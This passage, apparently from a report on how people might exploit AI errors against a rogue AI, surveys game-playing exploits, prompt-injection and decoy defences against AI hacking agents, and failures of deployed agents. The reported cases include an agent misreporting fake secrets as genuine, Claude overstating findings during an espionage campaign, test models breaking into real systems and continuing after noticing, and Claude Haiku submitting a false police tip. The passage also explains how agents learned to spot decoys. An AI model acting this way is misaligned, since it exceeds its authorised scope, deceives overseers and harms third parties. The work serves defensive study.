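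Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from the new network. An extra knight was more than enough for the human player in March but not enough in December. Nakamura's result was good by comparison with other top players. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Guier (2025) quotes a count by Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions of Leela on his home computers, in which players from the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 earlier games, without a single win.

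Having more time to think helps human players a great deal against chess engines. Benjamin, a grandmaster of retirement age with a lower rating than Nakamura's, won his match with an hour per game. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day, Kaufman let Leela search 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, and it won one of the remaining five games and drew four. Kaufman acknowledged that the improvement could have been luck. In the same week, the world number two, Fabiano Caruana, played nine fast games against Leela, which started without a knight, and lost 8.5 to 0.5.

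The Jerusalem games show that a player with a large advantage can still have little room for error. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody won with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and that some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Kaufman estimates there that Leela, playing a slow game without a rook, would be evenly matched with an international master rated about 2400.

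That estimate gives a rough idea of what a rook is worth. One player's account on Lichess, a free chess server, puts Leela's own rating at about 3800. By the standard rating formula, a player who is 1,400 points weaker should score

1 / (1 + 10^(1400/400)) ≈ 0.03%

or about one point in 3,000 games. One extra rook raises this to 50%. Nobody should take the first figure too literally, since ratings this far apart are partly guesswork, but it is clear that a fairly ordinary material advantage can cancel an enormous gap in skill.

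The players who beat Leela at odds used straightforward methods. The Lichess account recommends staying calm, keeping the position simple and open, protecting the king and exchanging pieces. Exchanges help because an extra piece matters more when fewer pieces remain. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. An amateur in the same discussion tried the old method of closing the position in games where Leela started without a rook. He drew 5 and lost the other 9. Even the draws weren't much of an achievement with that advantage, because Leela generally accepts a draw when it is far behind.

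In these games the machine exploits predictable human errors. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, explains that the developers of the chess program Leela limit how far it searches. When it searches deeper, it finds that every move loses against perfect play and picks the one that would hold out longest against another program. With a shallower search, it tries moves that a strong opponent could refute but a human probably won't. Playing without its queen in games of one minute per player, it won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 against opponents rated over 3000 on Lichess. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares playing against Leela to playing chess while tired.

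This way of playing is risky against strong opponents. Lichess shows Leela retreating a knight just to avoid an exchange, a move that an opponent of its own strength would probably punish. Defenders with a strong AI system of their own could likewise punish a rogue AI that gambled on human mistakes, while defenders without one might never notice the opportunity.

By March 2026 Leela could give up its queen for a knight and still beat nearly everyone at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, with a total score of 20 to 14 after losing on the first day. Estimates of how large an advantage people would need over a machine will probably rise once someone trains the machine to play at a disadvantage.

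### Poker programs that were far from unbeatable

Poker players hide their cards, so a good strategy has to be unpredictable as well as strong. Most research has used the two-player form of Texas hold'em. The no-limit version, in which players can bet any amount, has far too many possible situations for a computer to solve directly. Programs of the mid-2010s therefore solved a smaller game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. They looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In the smaller game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is almost impossible to exploit.

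Lisý and Bowling (2017), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how well this protection carried over to the full game. Their attacker has access to the program's strategy, so after each action it can calculate how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then chooses the bet, call or fold that would earn the most if neither player bet again. This crude method gives only a lower limit on what a perfect opponent could win, but it beat leading programs by more than three big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). That is over four times the 0.75 big blinds a hand that a player loses by always folding.

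Human opponents had no such access to a program's strategy, and these programs played well against ordinary opponents. The gap between average-case and worst-case performance was at least as wide in poker as in Go.

Better methods for approximating an equilibrium closed much of this gap. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling and colleagues (2015) computed a strategy that can be exploited for less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand in the simpler version with fixed bet sizes. For the no-limit game, Moravčík and colleagues (2017) built DeepStack, which computes a new strategy for each situation as it arises instead of looking one up from a smaller game. Lisý and Bowling's attack lost money against DeepStack, though a cleverer attack might still succeed.

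Another program, Libratus, repaired itself during a match. *Superhuman AI for Heads-up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes 20 days of play against four leading professionals, who compared notes and searched for weaknesses together. This was the right plan for beating a fixed system, but each night Libratus computed better responses to the bet sizes that the professionals had most often used to target gaps in its strategy. Libratus won by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands.

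Search can also protect a program in games too complicated for these equilibrium methods. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, studied a fantasy card game whose champion program, ByteRL, plays without looking ahead. An opponent trained against ByteRL wins about 90% of games against it. Rubin built a program that samples possible hidden cards and searches for good plans. It was only slightly better than ByteRL in direct play, but trained opponents won 62% to 69% of their games against it, depending on the settings. The setting that considered more possible hands was easier to exploit. So two programs that perform about equally in ordinary matches can differ greatly in how well they resist a trained opponent, and extra computation doesn't always make a program harder to exploit.

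### Tricks against AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Video games are closer to a physical conflict than board games are, since both sides act at once and can't see everything. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018, with a different version of the program playing each game.

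On 24 January 2019, MaNa won a one-game live rematch against a new version of AlphaStar, which had to move its view around the map as a human player does and had trained that way for only seven days. While AlphaStar's army was advancing, MaNa flew two powerful units into the back of its base. AlphaStar turned the whole army around. MaNa lifted the units out, waited for the army to leave and dropped them again. AlphaStar kept marching back and forth while MaNa built the force that beat it.

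The trick worked several times in that game, but nobody knows whether it would have worked in another. DeepMind later trained AlphaStar against "exploiters", programs trained only to find flaws in the main ones. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reports that the final version ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official servers. It played there anonymously, so its opponents couldn't prepare for it, and the ranking reflects its average performance more than its worst.

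In 2017 OpenAI let visitors at a tournament play one-against-one matches of the game Dota 2 against its program, and they soon found several tricks for beating it. In one, which other people could easily copy, the player got the computer-controlled soldiers that appear regularly on each side to chase him around the map. The program failed to respond effectively and slowly lost its defensive tower.

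OpenAI Five, the later version for teams of five, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then spent several days playing anyone who wanted a game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that it won 99.4% of these 7,257 games. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so at least 16 of those teams beat it only once. Those single wins look more like luck or a very good day than a method everyone could follow. However, one team reportedly won ten games in a row. At the average human win rate of 0.6%, luck can't explain such a streak, so that team had probably found a repeatable method, even if few others managed to copy it.

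### What a real conflict would change

Both sides in these matches had to follow rules that neither could change. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* observes that a losing player could flip over the board, though this would probably count as a forfeit. In a real conflict, the equivalent might be the best move available. Another point in that discussion is that a rogue AI would find it hard to outthink a missile on its way to the server farm.

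*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) tested game-playing programs against an adversary that could remove some of their legal moves. In a small chasing game, the program averaged +0.70 points normally. Removing "up" everywhere made no difference, because the program found another way round. When the adversary learned to remove the most important move in each position, the average fell to −0.58. In simplified poker, programs didn't recover even with further training under the new restrictions. These were very simple programs, and the adversary controlled the game itself. But the experiment suggests that defenders who control some of a rogue AI's surroundings, such as its accounts or power supply, could gain more from cutting off a crucial option at the right moment than from waiting for the AI to make a mistake.

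Games also let people try again after losing. Nakamura and other masters could play Rybka as often as they liked while they worked out how to beat it. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) automates this kind of search for a football video game. The method places the players and ball in many different positions and keeps those where the program does much worse than another program would. This requires being able to set up any situation at will. Defenders in a real conflict might get only one attempt, and people won only about 0.6% of their games against OpenAI Five.

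People fighting a rogue AI might not know their opponent either. Xiong said that many earlier games against another version of Leela had helped him win the prize. MaNa had played AlphaStar five times before the rematch and had weeks to think about it. He won none of those five games, which were against versions he had never played before.

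## Experiments on stopping AI agents through their errors

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions with tools over many steps. When an agent tries to break into a computer network, it decides what to do next by reading what the network sends back. The network's owners control that text, so they can mislead the agent in ways that a chess player can't mislead a chess program. The attacking agents in these experiments do what their operators want, so they aren't rogue AIs, but the network's defenders face much the same problem.

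### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection, an AI agent reads text that someone has planted and wrongly obeys it as an instruction. Criminals can use it to hijack other people's agents. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, used it to defend a computer against an attacking agent.

The defense system Mantis runs decoys alongside a computer's real services, such as a file server that lets anyone log in or a website with an obvious flaw. When an AI agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis adds an instruction to the decoy's reply, formatted so that a person wouldn't see it on a screen. In one version, the instruction led the agent to give the defenders control of the attacker's machine. In the other, it led the agent to search an endless tree of fake folders with tempting names.

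Pasquini and colleagues tested three attacking agents, running mainly on the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice computers with simple weaknesses. Without Mantis, the agents usually succeeded in nine or ten attempts out of ten. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, and the hidden instruction worked in about 95%. The simple weaknesses made the test harder for Mantis, since an agent needed only a few steps to find the real way in. Most of Mantis's failures happened because the agent botched its attack on the decoy and moved on to a real service, so a more skilful agent might have been easier to trap.

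Congratulating the agent on its progress and suggesting a next step that fitted its goal worked better than ordering it to ignore its earlier instructions. Once the agents entered the fake folders, they never backed out, even when one folder appeared to contain thousands of others.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) exploited a wider range of weaknesses, including language models' biases, their limited memory and the way they split text into pieces. Its defences hide real assets, plant fake credentials that expose an AI attacker, and trap agents in loops. According to *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), these defences protected all eleven test computers, and most of the techniques did not need prompt injection.

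Newer models have surpassed the ones that Mantis defeated. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind attacks, notes that developers increasingly design both models and the surrounding software to resist prompt injection. They have a commercial reason to do this, because their customers' agents read emails and websites that strangers wrote. Defenders should be wary of relying on an error that the AI's developers already want to fix.

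### Decoys that an agent can ignore

A decoy can also work without hidden instructions. Honest users have no reason to use a fake password or a fake server, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. But an intruder that finds a better target may never use the decoy.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set up a mock database with several decoys and one real weakness, a page that revealed a working access key. A small model with 9.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) read the key and copied the protected records in six requests, without touching a decoy. It did this in two sessions, one with fixed decoys and one with decoys that adapted to the attacker.

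Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been and ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions with the real key on the page and in none of the 20 with the page removed. It also stole nothing in the 20 sessions with the fake key, so the decoy prevented no more thefts than the ordinary repair of removing the page. However, the model used the fake key in 19 of those sessions, and the system identified it and cut it off. With only 20 sessions per condition, the model's true theft rate against either defence could be as high as 16%.

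In a separate experiment, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one it found on the page, and the system cut it off as well. This could be a serious problem for people fighting a rogue AI, since they would probably depend on AI agents of their own.

### Sending the attacker to a copy

*AgentTrap* (2026) describes a decoy that adapts its false feedback to the attacker's actions. The decoy got attacking agents to reveal the keys to their own online services in 18.8% of runs. But *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attackers could still reach the real vulnerability, and their success rate fell only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

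Roh and colleagues built a defence that needs the agent to take the bait only once:

1. Before any attack, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 study a web application's code. They predict where an attacker will probe, then design fake pages, misleading hints and fake passwords.
2. A program called a router watches each visitor. It identifies a visitor as an attacker if the visitor opens a decoy, uses a fake password or sends something that looks like an attack to one of the predicted places.
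3. From that request on, the router sends everything from that visitor to an isolated copy of the application, which contains a fake secret.

The two attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had already used in real intrusions. In this experiment, ARTEX ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each attacker tried each task once with the defence and once without it.

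| Attacker | Tasks | Successes without the defence | Successes with the defence | Attacks that worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The zero in the second row comes from 31 valid runs, so it is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%. Roh and colleagues also designed the defence around Opus 4.8's behaviour on the first 40 tasks. They tried an extended version in which a model invented new decoys during the attack and the router followed extra rules. Opus 4.8's successes fell from five to one, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

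ARTEX's attacks often worked, but on a copy instead of the real target. The defence therefore relied on the agent not knowing where its requests were going, rather than on it being bad at hacking. Keeping that information private could defeat even a faultless reasoner, because no agent can tell a copy from the original if the two look identical. But the copy's internal names differed from the original's, and in seven runs these names were visible to an agent that had gained control of the copy.

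The router also has to identify the attacker in time. It usually identified ARTEX within about six requests and half a minute. The planning agents predicted the location of the real weakness in only 22 of 39 plans, but ARTEX tended to probe widely and reveal itself elsewhere first. An agent that went straight to a weakness the planners had missed would probably have got in. Roh and colleagues didn't test an attacker that changes its identity, which the router would treat as a new visitor. They also didn't compare the copy with blocking the visitor, so it is unclear how much the deception adds.

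### What happens when the agent is warned

Roh and colleagues warned both attackers in every run to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and to check them. The warning didn't stop ARTEX from triggering the router. ARTEX also reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of its 120 defended tasks, and in 20 of those 30 it had not managed a working attack. Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret as the real one in 80 defended runs.

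In five of its reports, ARTEX called one item a decoy but presented another fake as real. It once worked out from a failed login that a leaked password was a decoy, then reported a secret key from the same file as genuine. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) documents a similar failure outside computer security, in which models recognised that a problem had no solution and still reported solving it. If a rogue AI had this weakness, a trap could work even after the AI noticed it.

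A more specific warning had a much larger effect. Cordeiro and colleagues ran two groups of attacking agents with the same models, tools and targets, but only one group's instructions explained the telltale signs of well-known decoys. The informed agents correctly identified 97% of the decoys, compared with 19% for the other group, and mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. These figures come from 1,544 attack reports across three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

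The telltale signs appeared about equally often in the data both groups collected. The uninformed agents had the evidence but didn't conclude, as people would, that it indicated deception. Changing the instructions was enough to fix this. A rogue AI could make the same change itself, since researchers have published the signs.

The two warnings probably had such different effects because both the wording and the decoys differed. Cordeiro and colleagues used free, widely available decoy programs with known quirks, while Roh and colleagues had new decoys written for each application. Decoys that defenders design themselves and keep secret should therefore stay effective longer than standard ones.

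Recognising a decoy may also let an agent use it against its owner. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that an attacker could disable one decoy while basic checks still indicated that it was running, and could cause another decoy to report false information. Defenders who relied on either decoy would have been worse off than without it.

Suspecting that decoys are present can slow an attacker down. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional security testers in which those who knew there might be decoys made less progress, even when they couldn't tell which machines were fake. *Say Shibboleth* mentions AI agents that skip any machine they suspect of being a decoy. Defenders facing such an agent might benefit from making their real machines look like decoys.

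### Easy questions that strong models still get wrong

Decoys exploit what an agent believes about its surroundings. Defenders might also hope that the agent is bad at something people find easy. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to measure this kind of failure. Its 544 questions include the one about coffee mugs.

Google DeepMind began work on Humanity's First Exam with embarrassing AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for an advanced model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the exam groups its questions into 136 families, each with an original question and three variations in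 wording, objects or layout.

Because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed, the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions, but they may show how quickly such errors disappear. They selected the questions in May and June 2026, and in the study published that November, the five best models got nearly all of them right on a single try. Someone who had collected these questions in the spring to use against a rogue AI would have found most of them nearly useless by the autumn, at least against the best models.

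Faisal reports that when a model had to be right every time, the five best scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest, and the weakest of the 18 models scored well below 50%. When Kelly and colleagues instead gave credit for at least one success in several tries, the five best all scored 100%. So these models can usually solve such problems, but not reliably, and an opponent could often benefit from their failures only by waiting for one.

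Most of the wrong answers involved vision, where extra reasoning helped little, probably because a model that misreads a picture reasons from the wrong facts and gets no sign of the mistake. KataGo had a similar problem when deeper search relied on its flawed evaluation of rings.

Public testing also helps developers find errors to fix. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reported that Google launched the exam with a three-week contest offering $50,000 in prizes for simple tasks that leading models still fail. Defenders who want to save an exploit for a future conflict have to keep it secret, but developers can't fix a dangerous error in a widely used system until somebody tells them about it.

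### Whether the remaining errors are predictable

People can't plan around errors that vary from run to run the way they can plan around systematic ones. Hägele and colleagues expect variable errors to become more prominent as capable models take on harder tasks, and expect failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Some newer results suggest that the strongest models' remaining errors are quite consistent. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested twelve models on 226 questions about land changes in satellite images, asking each question three times. The last column of the table shows how many of a model's wrong answers came from questions it got wrong all three times.

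| Model | Questions right every time | Sometimes right | Wrong every time | Share of wrong answers from questions wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 18 | 34 | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 | 62% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 44 | 53 | 129 | 83% |

Opus, the stronger of two models from the same company, got 13 questions right only some of the time, compared with 83 for Haiku, and 20 wrong every time, compared with 50. An opponent of Opus would therefore have fewer errors to exploit, but could rely on a larger share of them.

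This isn't a general rule. Although Qwen 3.7 Flash is much weaker than Opus, most of its wrong answers also came from questions it got wrong on every run. Three runs per question is a small sample, and a mistake in the official answer would look like a consistent error by the model.

A model's overall score doesn't show how consistent it is. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one set on every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. The difference between their scores on the first run was not statistically significant.

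Models from different companies share some consistent errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested the visual perception of eight models, giving each model three attempts at every question. All eight models failed 461 of the 2,876 questions (16%) on every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of all 24 attempts at a given question failing would be about 1 in 17 million. The models did worst at counting, with accuracy ranging from 4.6% to 27.5%.

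Errors shared by many models are especially useful to defenders, who could find them in a commercial system and try to exploit them in a rogue AI they had no copy of. But visual errors would help only if the AI needed to see, so they could matter a great deal against a machine that relies on cameras to guard a building and hardly at all against one that attacks through software.

Strong models fail at vision in several ways. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined 380 failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on interactive puzzles meant to tell people from machines, and sorted them into ten causes. One was confusion about viewpoints, as when a model counted a person twice because they appeared on two cameras. This confusion explained only 17 of the failures, though it is easy to understand and could be easy to provoke.

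AI models also outperform people on some visual tests. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of questions about space and movement in real scenes, even when it did little reasoning. People did better than the standard models on simulated scenes. The comparison between people and models is rough because they answered different selections of questions.

Many of the human errors in *FlowBench* were predictable. On questions where movement had changed which object was nearer, people were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer would have been correct before the movement. A machine with this information could exploit these errors, much as people hope to exploit a machine's miscounting.

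### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel offer a reason to expect uneven abilities to last. They distinguish "familiar" intelligence, which works in ways people recognise from their own minds, from "strange" intelligence, which combines great strengths with failures that few humans would share.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. A single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary, because there are enormously many possible goals and environments and no natural way to weight them. It would also be misleading, because a machine with a different design and history from ours can be far better than us at one task and far worse at another. They conclude that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks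 that seem obvious to people.

One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people don't notice, yet a program that recognised the original gives the altered version an absurd label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments indicated that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Some critics instead take the error as proof that the program never understood the picture.

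If that is right, blind spots are most likely where a machine solves a problem differently from people, even if it usually reaches the same answer. People can't easily find them by imagining what would confuse a clever but unfeeling person, which is roughly how screenwriters came up with love and paradoxes as ways to defeat machines. They need to test the machine itself, preferably by having another machine search for failures, which is how researchers found the ring attack on KataGo.

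Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages over AI as long as the two have different designs. This is limited support for human defenders, because they can't tell from it which advantages will remain, and recent progress in vision makes it risky to count on any particular one. AI's remaining blind spots may also have nothing to do with fighting people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view also implies that the failures people find funniest are poor evidence of what a machine can do. Optical illusions fool people too, but that isn't evidence that people are stupid. They warn that the stranger an intelligence is, the easier it may be for people to miss what it is doing. Defenders who see a machine miscount coffee mugs might decide that it couldn't be planning an attack on their network.

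## What the mistakes of deployed systems have shown

Testers look for an AI system's mistakes in the laboratory, but when a system works in an office or on the open internet, its mistakes emerge in less orderly ways. People provoke some on purpose, others spoil the system's own work, and some go unnoticed for months.

### Mistakes that people provoked

DARPA, the US military's research agency, once tested a robot built to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology, describes the test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives the details. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the robot so that it could learn what people look like. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot before it detected them, and all eight succeeded. Two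 hid under a cardboard box and giggled audibly the whole time, DARPA official Phil Root told Scharre. Two others somersaulted for 300 metres, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The robot had learned to recognise people walking, and a person doing somersaults looks quite different. Scharre calls this distributional shift, meaning that a system has to interpret something unlike its training data. The Marines could guess the weakness without a copy of the software, presumably because they had supplied the data themselves. Knowing how a rogue AI was trained might give defenders similar clues, but a language model's training data covers so much that the gaps are harder to guess.

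Another week of training that included somersaults would probably have fixed that weakness. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not reflect what AI could do by 2023, but that there would always be such edge cases and people would keep finding new methods. Any human sentry would have heard the giggling, so the trick also depended on the robot working alone.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has collected more evidence of this kind by letting Claude run shops. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the chat program Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and Anthropic reports that they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to supply anything dangerous,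 but they talked it into handing out discount codes, cutting prices it had already set and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube.

One employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Staff could still exploit the mistake after one of them had explained it to Claudius.

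Later that year Anthropic tried newer models with better tools. Claudius could now always see what each item had cost, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. After that, almost no weeks ended in a loss. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. *Project Vend* (2025) attributes this partly to both agents running on the same model and sharing many of its blind spots. A rogue AI that relied on copies of itself to check its plans could have the same problem.

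The new version coped well with honest customers but badly with dishonest ones. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for one suggestion. Claudius believed it, then confused naming the chief executive with electing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The people running the experiment had to reverse the appointment. In another case, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price. The engineer may not have known that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out the law.

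In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions. According to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, the older one followed its rules until nearly 70 journalists joined the conversation. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. A colleague then accused it of breaking an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. It lost more than $1,000.

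The newer version, with Cash in charge, held out for a while. Long then forged company documents, including minutes in which a board suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the news on to Cash, who accepted it, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the length of the conversations may have contributed, because a language model can process only so much text at once and may lose track of its goals as a conversation gets longer.

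An AI agent did better in a 2026 test. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One of them produced a fake letter on hotel letterhead that told Vendo to treat a request as official, and Vendo rejected it. This is weak evidence that forged documents no longer work, because Vendo may have been refusing the request itself. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson responded with relief that Vendo wouldn't supply illegal goods, which suggests that the letter asked for some, and even the first Claudius refused dangerous requests. There is also no sign that anyone spent 140 messages trying to break Vendo.

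### Mistakes that spoiled the system's own work

Vendo still lost track of several orders when it faced dozens of requests at once, and it recorded purchases that it had never made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. This was a milder, real case of the overload that the Brain suffers in Dickson's story, but Vendo became unreliable instead of seizing up, and it recovered before the mistake did much damage.

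Luna, another Andon Labs agent, has run a shop in San Francisco since April 2026. It wrote an attendance policy for its human staff and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended a dismissal. Andon Labs staff had to prompt Luna to search its memory for a policy. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) adds that the problem had lasted for months. In a separate incident in July, when Luna was running on the much stronger Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna logged it as "no issue". There is no sign that anybody exploited this leniency on purpose, though it would have been easy.

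The shop's finances are weaker evidence of bad decisions than they look. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000 in revenue and had about $60,000 left of its $100,000 budget. Luna did charge $48 for a book that normally costs $25. But the AI itself cost about $20,000 and the lease is $7,500 a month, so a human manager might well have lost money too.

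Some failures of this kind have no pattern that an opponent could use. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when employees objected, it repeatedly emailed Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security told it the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Defenders would have had most of a day to exploit the confusion, but they could not have chosen when it happened.

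A much more serious operation also suffered from invented facts. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. It believes the Chinese state sponsored them. They attacked about 30 targets, including large technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in through it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. Live Science reports that outside experts disagree about how autonomous the campaign was.

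Claude often overstated its findings. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the hackers had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle may not be large, because an agent could catch an invented password itself by trying it. It would be harder to correct an agent that overrates a stolen document. The hackers noticed these mistakes as they worked and Anthropic found them afterwards, but there is no evidence that any of the targets knew about them or caused them.

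It was the hackers who deliberately exploited Claude's errors. They told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. The same credulity that let journalists empty a vending machine made the espionage possible. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity because it went on for so long, and then took ten days to map its full extent. It could do this because Claude was running on Anthropic's own service, which left a record of the activity. A rogue AI on hardware that its developers didn't control would leave them no such record.

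### Mistakes that nobody noticed at the time

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest was in April, according to Virtualization Review (2026), which also reports that Anthropic stopped its security tests on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

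The models' task was to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a secret. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left them connected. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the model didn't recognise the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, and took this as a sign that it was in a simulation, as it already believed.

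Models that realised they were attacking a real target did not always stop. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the system it had entered was not part of the exercise, but according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Defenders who hoped to confuse a rogue AI about whether it was in a test would therefore need to know how that particular system would behave under each belief.

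None of the affected organisations noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, even though the models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

In October 2026, Anthropic published another report on unintended actions by its models. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performing them. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact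 fields blank, according to reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*.

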